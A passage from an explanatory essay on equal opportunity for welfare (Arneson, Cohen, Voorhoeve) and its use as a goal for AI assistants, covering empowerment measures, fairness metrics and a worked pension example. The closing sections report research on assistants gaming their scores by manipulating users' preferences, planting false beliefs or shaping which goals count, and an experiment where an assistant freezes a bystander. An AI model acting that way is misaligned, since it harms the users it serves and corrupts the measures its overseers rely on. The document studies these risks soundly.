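Arneson presented equal opportunity for welfare as attractive partly because it did not require perfectionism. Six years later, in reply to the case of Tiny Tim, he called his measure objectivist and was willing to combine it with perfectionism.

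Cohen agreed with Scanlon from the start that some objective assessment was unavoidable. Access to advantage assumes even more about what is good for people than opportunity for welfare does, because it requires a theory of welfare, a list of other advantages and a way to weigh them all.

### A standard for people who disagree

A measure that has to rely on an assumption about the good could at least rely on one that people with different values can accept. Clayton and Williams describe a Rawlsian argument for this. Reasonable people who have basic civil liberties will disagree deeply about what makes life worth living. A conception of justice should be able to win the support of all of them, and it cannot if it relies on a list of capabilities drawn from one contested ideal.

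Voorhoeve argues that a version of equal opportunity for welfare is the best way to combine equality and responsibility with respect for people's differing reasonable judgements of their own good. He requires a public standard of welfare to include, as far as is reasonable, the things each person wants for themselves, with the importance that person gives them. The standard should also avoid endorsing any one conception of welfare as superior to the others.

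In 1990, Arneson argued that preference satisfaction meets both requirements. He treats the good as "an empty basket" that each person fills according to their own considered evaluations. Elsie can put surfing in hers, and Clara can put buildings. But this account is neutral only about what people prefer, so someone who thinks a good life is an enjoyable one, whatever the person prefers, will disagree with using the middle column of the table.

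Voorhoeve rejects the basket for another reason. People can change their minds about which preferences are worth having, like the artist who might become a banker. He proposes instead a list of goods that people with different values can accept. Some are broad, such as developing one's capacities, living as one wants with family and friends, and succeeding in one's main endeavours, while others are more specific, such as health, leisure and wealth. The list should also include whatever helps people keep or develop the tastes and aims they want to have.

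Broad headings assume less about what is good for people than narrow ones. Elsie's surf shop scored only 60 on the objective list in the table, largely because it involves little of the knowledge or achievement that the list counts. Under a broader heading, such as success in one's main endeavours, a thriving surf shop may count for as much as a well-designed library.

The usual objection is that a single list, with the same weights for everyone, cannot fully respect each person's view of their own good. Clara may care far more about work than leisure, and Elsie the reverse. Voorhoeve replies that no measure can always respect everyone's view, since preference satisfaction fails to do so when people's values change. A shared list may therefore respect people's views as much as any measure can.

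This reply applies only to people whose deeper values change. In a note, Voorhoeve explains that ordinary changes of taste cause no difficulty. If a hedonist books a fish restaurant for her birthday and then stops liking fish, we can still compare her options by how much pleasure they would give her, because she has valued pleasure all along. For people whose deeper values stay the same, preference satisfaction can use exactly the weights they would choose, which a shared list cannot do. Which measure is more respectful overall therefore depends partly on how often people's deeper values change.

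### Resources and responsibility

Resource measures assume less about what is good for people, though not always as little as they seem to. Clayton and Williams note that Rawls justified his primary goods by an ideal of what citizens need, not just by finding out what people want. He later stressed that this ideal was political and that people with different views of the good life could share it.

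Dworkin's envy test assumes no ideal of what is good for people, because it depends only on whether they would rather have someone else's resources. Clayton and Williams describe two cases in which this may not be enough. Having children is more burdensome for women than for men, but many women would not exchange their reproductive capacities for a man's. These women do not envy men, yet many people think justice requires compensating them for the extra burden. A man who wishes he could bear children does envy women, but many people would deny that his wish alone shows an inequality that matters. If these judgements are right, we cannot tell which complaints are serious without some view of what people need.

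Opportunity and access measures also need an account of responsibility. Clayton and Williams imagine Cautious Carl and Daring Dan, who could lead equally secure lives until Dan takes up a risky sport without insurance and has an accident that paralyses him. We can record that Dan is less happy or less mobile than Carl without knowing how he was paralysed, but to compare their access to advantage, we have to decide whether Dan is responsible for the accident.

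| Measure | What its user must decide about the good | Needs an account of responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Resources held | Which goods to count and how to value them | No |
| Welfare | What welfare is | No |
| Midfare on its own | Which conditions and abilities matter, and how much | No |
| Opportunity for welfare | What welfare is, including in lives the person does not lead | Yes |
| Access to advantage | What welfare is, what else is an advantage, and how to weigh them | Yes |

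The first row covers only what people hold. Equal opportunity for resources and Dworkin's full theory also need an account of responsibility.

### Judging only where the theories agree

A cautious government could avoid choosing a theory of welfare by ranking people only when all the theories agree. It would then treat Dev as worse placed than Clara, but would not rank Clara and Elsie. This policy is useful because severe pain, hunger and early death are bad on almost any theory.

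But it is neutral only between the theories on the government's list. Suppose we add a fourth, ascetic theory, according to which suffering improves a life. By this theory, Dev has better options than Clara, so the government can no longer rank them. Leaving the ascetic theory out is sensible, but the obvious reason to do so is that it is wrong about what is good for people. The more theories the government admits, the fewer pairs of people it can rank. If each theory ranked each pair by a coin toss, three theories would agree about a quarter of all pairs and four about an eighth. Real theories agree more often, mainly in cases of serious deprivation.

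Agreement about who is worse off also doesn't settle how much that person is owed. Dev is 20 points behind Clara on enjoyment, 10 on preference satisfaction and 5 on the objective list, and a point doesn't mean the same thing on each measure. If a drug could cure his pain, the government could pay for it without choosing between these figures. Since nothing cures it, the government must compensate him in some other way, and it needs a scale to decide how much compensation is enough.

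Refusing to rank people is hardest to defend when the government has to choose between them. Suppose it has a single grant for whoever has the worst options. Clara should not get it, because Dev's options are worse than hers on all three theories. The grant should go to Dev on the enjoyment and preference-satisfaction theories, but to Elsie on the objective-list theory. Following the majority of the theories would mean treating all three as equally credible, which is controversial. The government could toss a coin, and citizens who disagree about welfare might accept that as fair. But a coin toss would give Dev and Elsie equal chances, although none of the theories implies that their claims are equal. If the government withheld the grant until the theories agreed, neither of them would get help.

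## Opportunity measures as goals for AI systems

The designers of an AI assistant are less able than a government to put off choosing between Dev and Elsie, because they train the assistant to raise some score and have to decide what that score measures.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) observes that the wish to improve users' welfare motivates research on aligning language models, but that this research has not made welfare an explicit design principle. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems should help people flourish. It deliberately does not favor one theory of the good life, so an assistant built on that plan could not rank Clara and Elsie.

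Other researchers avoid theories of welfare and score an assistant by how much its user can do. Nobody seems to have built an AI objective on Arneson's measure or Cohen's. The closest work draws on Sen, and the AI researchers do not themselves make the comparisons below with Arneson's tree and Cohen's access.

### Counting the states a person can reach

In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as the greatest influence that someone's actions could have on the future state of the world. Let A be what a person does over the next few steps and S the state of the world afterwards. The person's empowerment is

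E = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula takes the uncertainty about the outcome before we know what the person does and subtracts the uncertainty that remains once we know. The maximum is over all the probabilities the person might assign to their actions, so empowerment measures the influence they could have, whether or not they use it. If each action leads to one state with certainty, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different states the person can reach.

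Arneson's tree also records what people could do, but it assigns a value to each course, whereas empowerment only counts them. Smith's courses were worth 80, 60 and 40, and Jones's were worth 80, 30 and 10. Each can reach three different lives, so each has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of empowerment. If Jones gains a fourth option, being executed, her empowerment rises to 2 bits, which is more than Smith's. The two measures also treat chance differently. Suppose a person can press either of two buttons, and each tosses a coin between the same two wonderful lives. Both courses would rank high on the tree, but the person has 0 bits of empowerment because it makes no difference which button they press.

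But empowerment requires much less information. An assistant needs only a model of what Jones's actions would lead to. It doesn't need to know what she wants, how well any life would suit her or how her welfare compares with Smith's.

### Helping without knowing the goal

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) tested empowerment as a goal for an assistant. They simulated a person in the middle of a small grid, surrounded by four blocks that only the assistant could move. The assistant could not see which square the person wanted to reach. Over 100 trials with different goals, they compared an assistant that raised the person's empowerment with others that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The reported step counts exclude failed trials.

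| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers it from all squares | 50% | 2.3 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the person's goal worked well when the assistant had a short list of candidate goals that included the right one. Otherwise, the assistant sometimes moved a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues, and never reached the goal. The empowerment assistant always cleared a way through, but the person took nearly twice as many steps as when the inference assistant guessed correctly.

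*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code. Empowerment is hard to compute for text, so the paper used predictability as a proxy. When a programmer's next text is easy to predict, typing it gives the programmer little influence over the finished program. The assistant was therefore trained to supply the longest continuation whose probability stayed above a threshold, then stop and let the programmer make the next decision.

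In tests where another language model played the programmer, this training raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192 per cent over a more ordinary kind of training. The researchers also asked 18 people to try the trained assistant and an untrained version that could suggest up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which. Most participants (78 per cent) said they would rather use the trained assistant. Participants saw fewer suggestions from it (about 208 each, compared with 333 from the untrained version) and accepted a larger share of them (8.1 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent).

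Its suggestions were also about half as long, which may explain part of the preference. The study measured what people liked and accepted during 15 minutes with each assistant, not whether they became better programmers. The shortcut also treats predictable decisions as unimportant, though they can be important. Arneson's whale campaigner would predictably turn down a job on a whaling ship, but she might well want to write the refusal herself.

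### Counting goals instead of states

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a case in which maximizing empowerment makes an assistant useless. A person has four possible goals and three moves. The assistant can block all four goals and let the person flip any of seven switches that affect nothing they care about. The person then has eight choices at each move (seven switches, or none), which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. Alternatively, the assistant can disable the switches and let the person reach any goal for certain. The person can then reach one of four goals at one of three moves, or do nothing. This gives only 13 possible sequences, or 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment chooses the switches.

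Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take their inspiration from Sen and count goals. For each goal that a person might have, they ask how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. If these figures are C₁, C₂ and so on, the person's power is

W = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ)

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to reliable options, and its suggested value is 2. With that value, a choice between two certain outcomes gives log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

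This measure is closer to Arneson's than empowerment is, because it asks what would happen if the person pursued each goal. Its probabilities also come from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. If two people have the same options, the one who handles them worse therefore has less power.

Heitzig and Potham adopt as an axiom that every goal counts equally, and they also require every possible state of the world to satisfy some goal. Arneson's objection to Sen therefore applies in full, because being able to scratch a neighbour's dog at the right moment adds as much to a person's power as being able to see a doctor. They deliberately accept a wide range of goals, since people's goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour. They also mention a compromise in which the assistant learns what a person probably wants and weights the goals accordingly. This would give less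 weight to scratching the dog, but also to goals that are improbable and still important, such as getting an ambulance in an emergency.

When there are several people, the simplest version of their formula for total power is

P = −log₂ (2^(−W₁) + 2^(−W₂) + …)

If two people have 1 bit each, P is 0. If an assistant takes away one person's last choice, leaving them with 0 bits, P falls below 0 however much power the other person gains. This protects people who have few options. The measure is closer to Arneson's later prioritarianism than to equality, because each person's power enters the sum separately.

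There is little evidence that opportunity measures work as goals for AI systems. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested a closely related measure on a small grid where a locked door blocked one simulated person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

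### Effects on other people

An assistant that gives its user more options may take options from other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for other people to meet.

The experiments on this problem used 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid. A simulated user and a bystander each walked towards goals that kept changing, while an assistant trained to help only the user moved boxes. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with this assistant than with one that acted at random.

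| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The results for the two goals differed most when the assistant could freeze the bystander. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference. The other assistant already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing them. Some harm came from inaction. In one layout, the bystander began in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user.

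Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to raise the sum of both people's empowerment. It increased the bystander's empowerment in about half of the 106 layouts where the ordinary version had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The experiments used toy worlds, and the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown. The difficulty is general, though, because equality depends on how people fare relative to each other, and an assistant that works as its designers intended can widen the gap between its user and everyone else.

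### Equal opportunity in automated decisions

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning do cite Arneson and Cohen, but they apply equal opportunity to single decisions, such as who gets a loan. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed that a system gives two groups equal opportunity if it approves the same proportion of the people in each group who would in fact repay. Consider a lender with these results:

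| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved, of those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Approved, of those who would not | 8 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| Approved, of all applicants | 56% | 38% |
| Would repay, of those approved | 86% | 63% |

The lender passes Hardt's test. It also passes a stricter one, equality of odds, because it approves applicants who would not repay at the same rate in both groups. It fails statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates, and predictive value parity, which requires, among other things, that approved applicants in both groups be equally likely to repay.

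Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, show that each test combines a theory of equal opportunity with an assumption about what people are responsible for. Equality of odds matches Rawls's theory if applicants deserve a loan exactly when they would repay it. Statistical parity matches his theory if all applicants are equally deserving. Predictive value parity matches Roemer's luck egalitarian theory if applicants are responsible for their predicted risk. When the tests conflict, as they do here, the lender therefore faces a moral choice. Heidari and colleagues name Arneson and Cohen among the philosophers who tried to separate choice from circumstance, but they leave out these philosophers' theories and take the line between choice and circumstance as given.

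Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, welcome the connection but object that mathematical proofs can hide moral commitments from the people who make them. They also point out that by the time a system decides on a job or loan, it is too late to give applicants the schooling they missed. Each decision also affects the next, since a borrower with a poor credit record gets a costlier loan, is more likely to default on it and ends up with a worse record. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) similarly notes that statistics about an AI system do not capture the extra support and education that equal opportunity may require.

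*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) extends the approach to generative AI and replaces Roemer's "effort" with a wider notion of what people deserve. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still lists Arneson and Cohen as background to Hardt's test.

Hardt's test differs greatly from Arneson's measure, which compares whole lives. If a lender refuses two people who would have repaid, one may borrow from her parents and lose almost nothing, while the other loses the only good branch of his decision tree. Hardt's test counts each case as one wrongful refusal.

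### Two people choosing a pension

Suppose an AI assistant helps two colleagues, Ruth and Colin, choose among their employer's 20 pension funds. They earn the same, and for each of them one fund would lead to a life worth 70 and any other to a life worth 50. Ruth is confident with money and has a 90 per cent chance of picking the fund that suits her. Colin finds the leaflets overwhelming and has a 41 per cent chance. Ruth's expected welfare is 68 and Colin's is about 58.

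If the assistant's goal is equal resources, it has little to do. Ruth and Colin have the same salary, employer contributions and list of funds, so it might only check that neither pays higher fees. Colin's confusion would matter only if the designers followed Dworkin and counted mental powers as resources.

Equal welfare would require too much of an AI system. The system would have to make Ruth's and Colin's lives go equally well whatever they chose, even if Ruth knowingly put her savings into a friend's failing restaurant, and the easiest way to do that would be to make their decisions for them.

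Under equal opportunity for welfare, the assistant has to close the gap of 10 between their prospects, and one way is to show Colin fewer funds. How many fewer depends on the measure. In a standard model of imperfect choice, which Heitzig and Potham also use, a person is some number of times likelier to pick the option they are looking for than any other given option. For Colin that number is 13. If the list includes the fund that suits him, the results are:

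| Funds on Colin's list | Chance he picks the right one | Expected welfare | Empowerment | Power, with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41% | 58 | 4.3 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 12 | 54% | 61 | 3.6 bits | 1.8 bits |
| 3 | 87% | 67 | 1.6 bits | 1.2 bits |

An assistant that maximized Colin's empowerment would show him all 20 funds, because empowerment ignores his mistakes. One that maximized his power would show him 12. Heitzig and Potham prove that the best list length in this model is about (13 − 1)/(ζ − 1), so their measure protects people from excessive choice. But an assistant maximizing it would still show Colin a list from which he chooses the wrong fund nearly half the time, because the measure includes his ability to get each of the 12 funds, even though only one is any good to him.

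With three funds, Colin's prospects almost match Ruth's. To draw up such a list, the assistant needs some information about which fund would suit him. That information need not be very accurate, since a list of three beats the full list as long as it includes the right fund at least 47 per cent of the time. Enrolling him directly in the right fund would do better and give him 70, but it would leave him no choice, which Arneson's measure counts as a loss only if Colin minds.

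Access to advantage changes the task in two ways. Automatic enrolment in a decent fund would give Colin access to a pension even though he did not choose it, as compulsory saving would. The designers would also need to decide how much weight to give income relative to welfare, for instance when deciding whether to recommend a fund that pays more but keeps Colin awake at night.

### Whether help weakens judgement

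The calculation so far treats Colin's judgement as fixed, but it may get worse if he always relies on the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) presents what it describes as the first large-scale evidence that people's conversations with AI assistants have a meaningful potential to disempower them. It warns that systems trained to satisfy users in the short term may learn behaviour that undermines them in the long term. This is evidence of a risk in how people use assistants, but showing that their judgement gets worse would take something like the randomized trials the paper recommends, in which some people use an assistant for months and then everyone makes a decision without one. The experiments on empowerment do not show this either, since they measured success, preference or influence while the help was available.

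Such a loss might not matter much to Colin's expected welfare. Suppose that after years of short lists, his chance of choosing well from the full list falls from 41 to 10 per cent. His expected welfare is now 52 instead of 58 without the assistant, but 67 with it. He is still better off than if he had never had the assistant, provided it remains available more than about 40 per cent of the time. On Arneson's measure, negotiating ability matters for what it leads to, so a dependable assistant can replace it. Anyone who thinks, as Begon does, that people should run their own lives will regard the decline as a loss even if the assistant never fails.

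Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging dependence by making the system assume, when it plans, that it has a small chance of starting to act at random or even against people's power. It would then have a reason to teach Colin how to compare funds, because he might need to do so alone.

### Prying, blaming and changing what people want

To value Colin's options by his welfare, an assistant must know a lot about his health, his family and how he copes with worry. Arneson's reply to Anderson about prying officials relied on the cost of investigations. An assistant that already handles someone's e-mail could investigate at almost no cost, so the reply is much weaker for AI systems than for welfare offices. The assistant's conclusions may also be wrong, and in the experiment by Du and colleagues, an assistant that considered the wrong goals sometimes did more harm than one that considered none.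 Measures of empowerment and power require less personal information, although even a good model of Colin's mistakes reveals quite a lot about him.

Designers can also use measures of opportunity to blame users. If Colin picks a bad fund after the assistant has shown him forty pages of accurate explanation, the designers can claim that he had the opportunity to choose well. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes this weakness, noting that equality of opportunity can exist in theory even if only a minority have a realistic chance of using the opportunity.

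Arneson's standard of reasonable prudence guards against such excuses, but someone has to estimate how much prudence to expect. If the assistant does, it can remove Colin's claim to help by expecting more of him, even though his situation hasn't changed. A system that gets credit for equalizing opportunity should therefore not set this standard. Even with the right standard, luck egalitarianism may be too unforgiving, an objection that *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) repeats. If Colin carelessly chose the wrong fund last year, the assistant can still help him switch.

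The remaining danger is that an assistant will raise its score by changing what people want. Ellis and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's values change over time and that training a system on their feedback can lead it to manipulate them. Suppose Colin has always hoped to retire to the coast. His pension gives him 60 units of resources but satisfies his preferences only to a level of 50. If the assistant persuades him to prefer staying in his flat, his satisfaction rises to 90 while his resources stay at 60.

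| How the designers score the assistant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 60 | 60 |
| Opportunity for preference satisfaction | 50 | 90 |
| Access to advantage, with equal weights | 55 | 75 |

Arneson's 1989 measure excludes the gain from talking Colin out of wanting the coast if he would still want it after calm and informed reflection. But if the assistant itself estimates what he would want, it can make the gain count again by changing the estimate. Fixing the preferences used in the measure at the start would prevent this, but the assistant would then get no credit for introducing him to something he came to love. Cohen's measure halves the reward for manipulation in this example, because changing Colin's mind about the coast doesn't raise his income.

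Measures that ignore people's actual wishes give an assistant less reason to change those wishes, but it can still manipulate people in other ways. Heitzig and Potham warn that their system might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if that made goals easier to attain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a system scored on attainable goals may be able to raise its score by influencing which goals count. For example, an assistant that drew up Colin's list of possible goals could leave out the coast.
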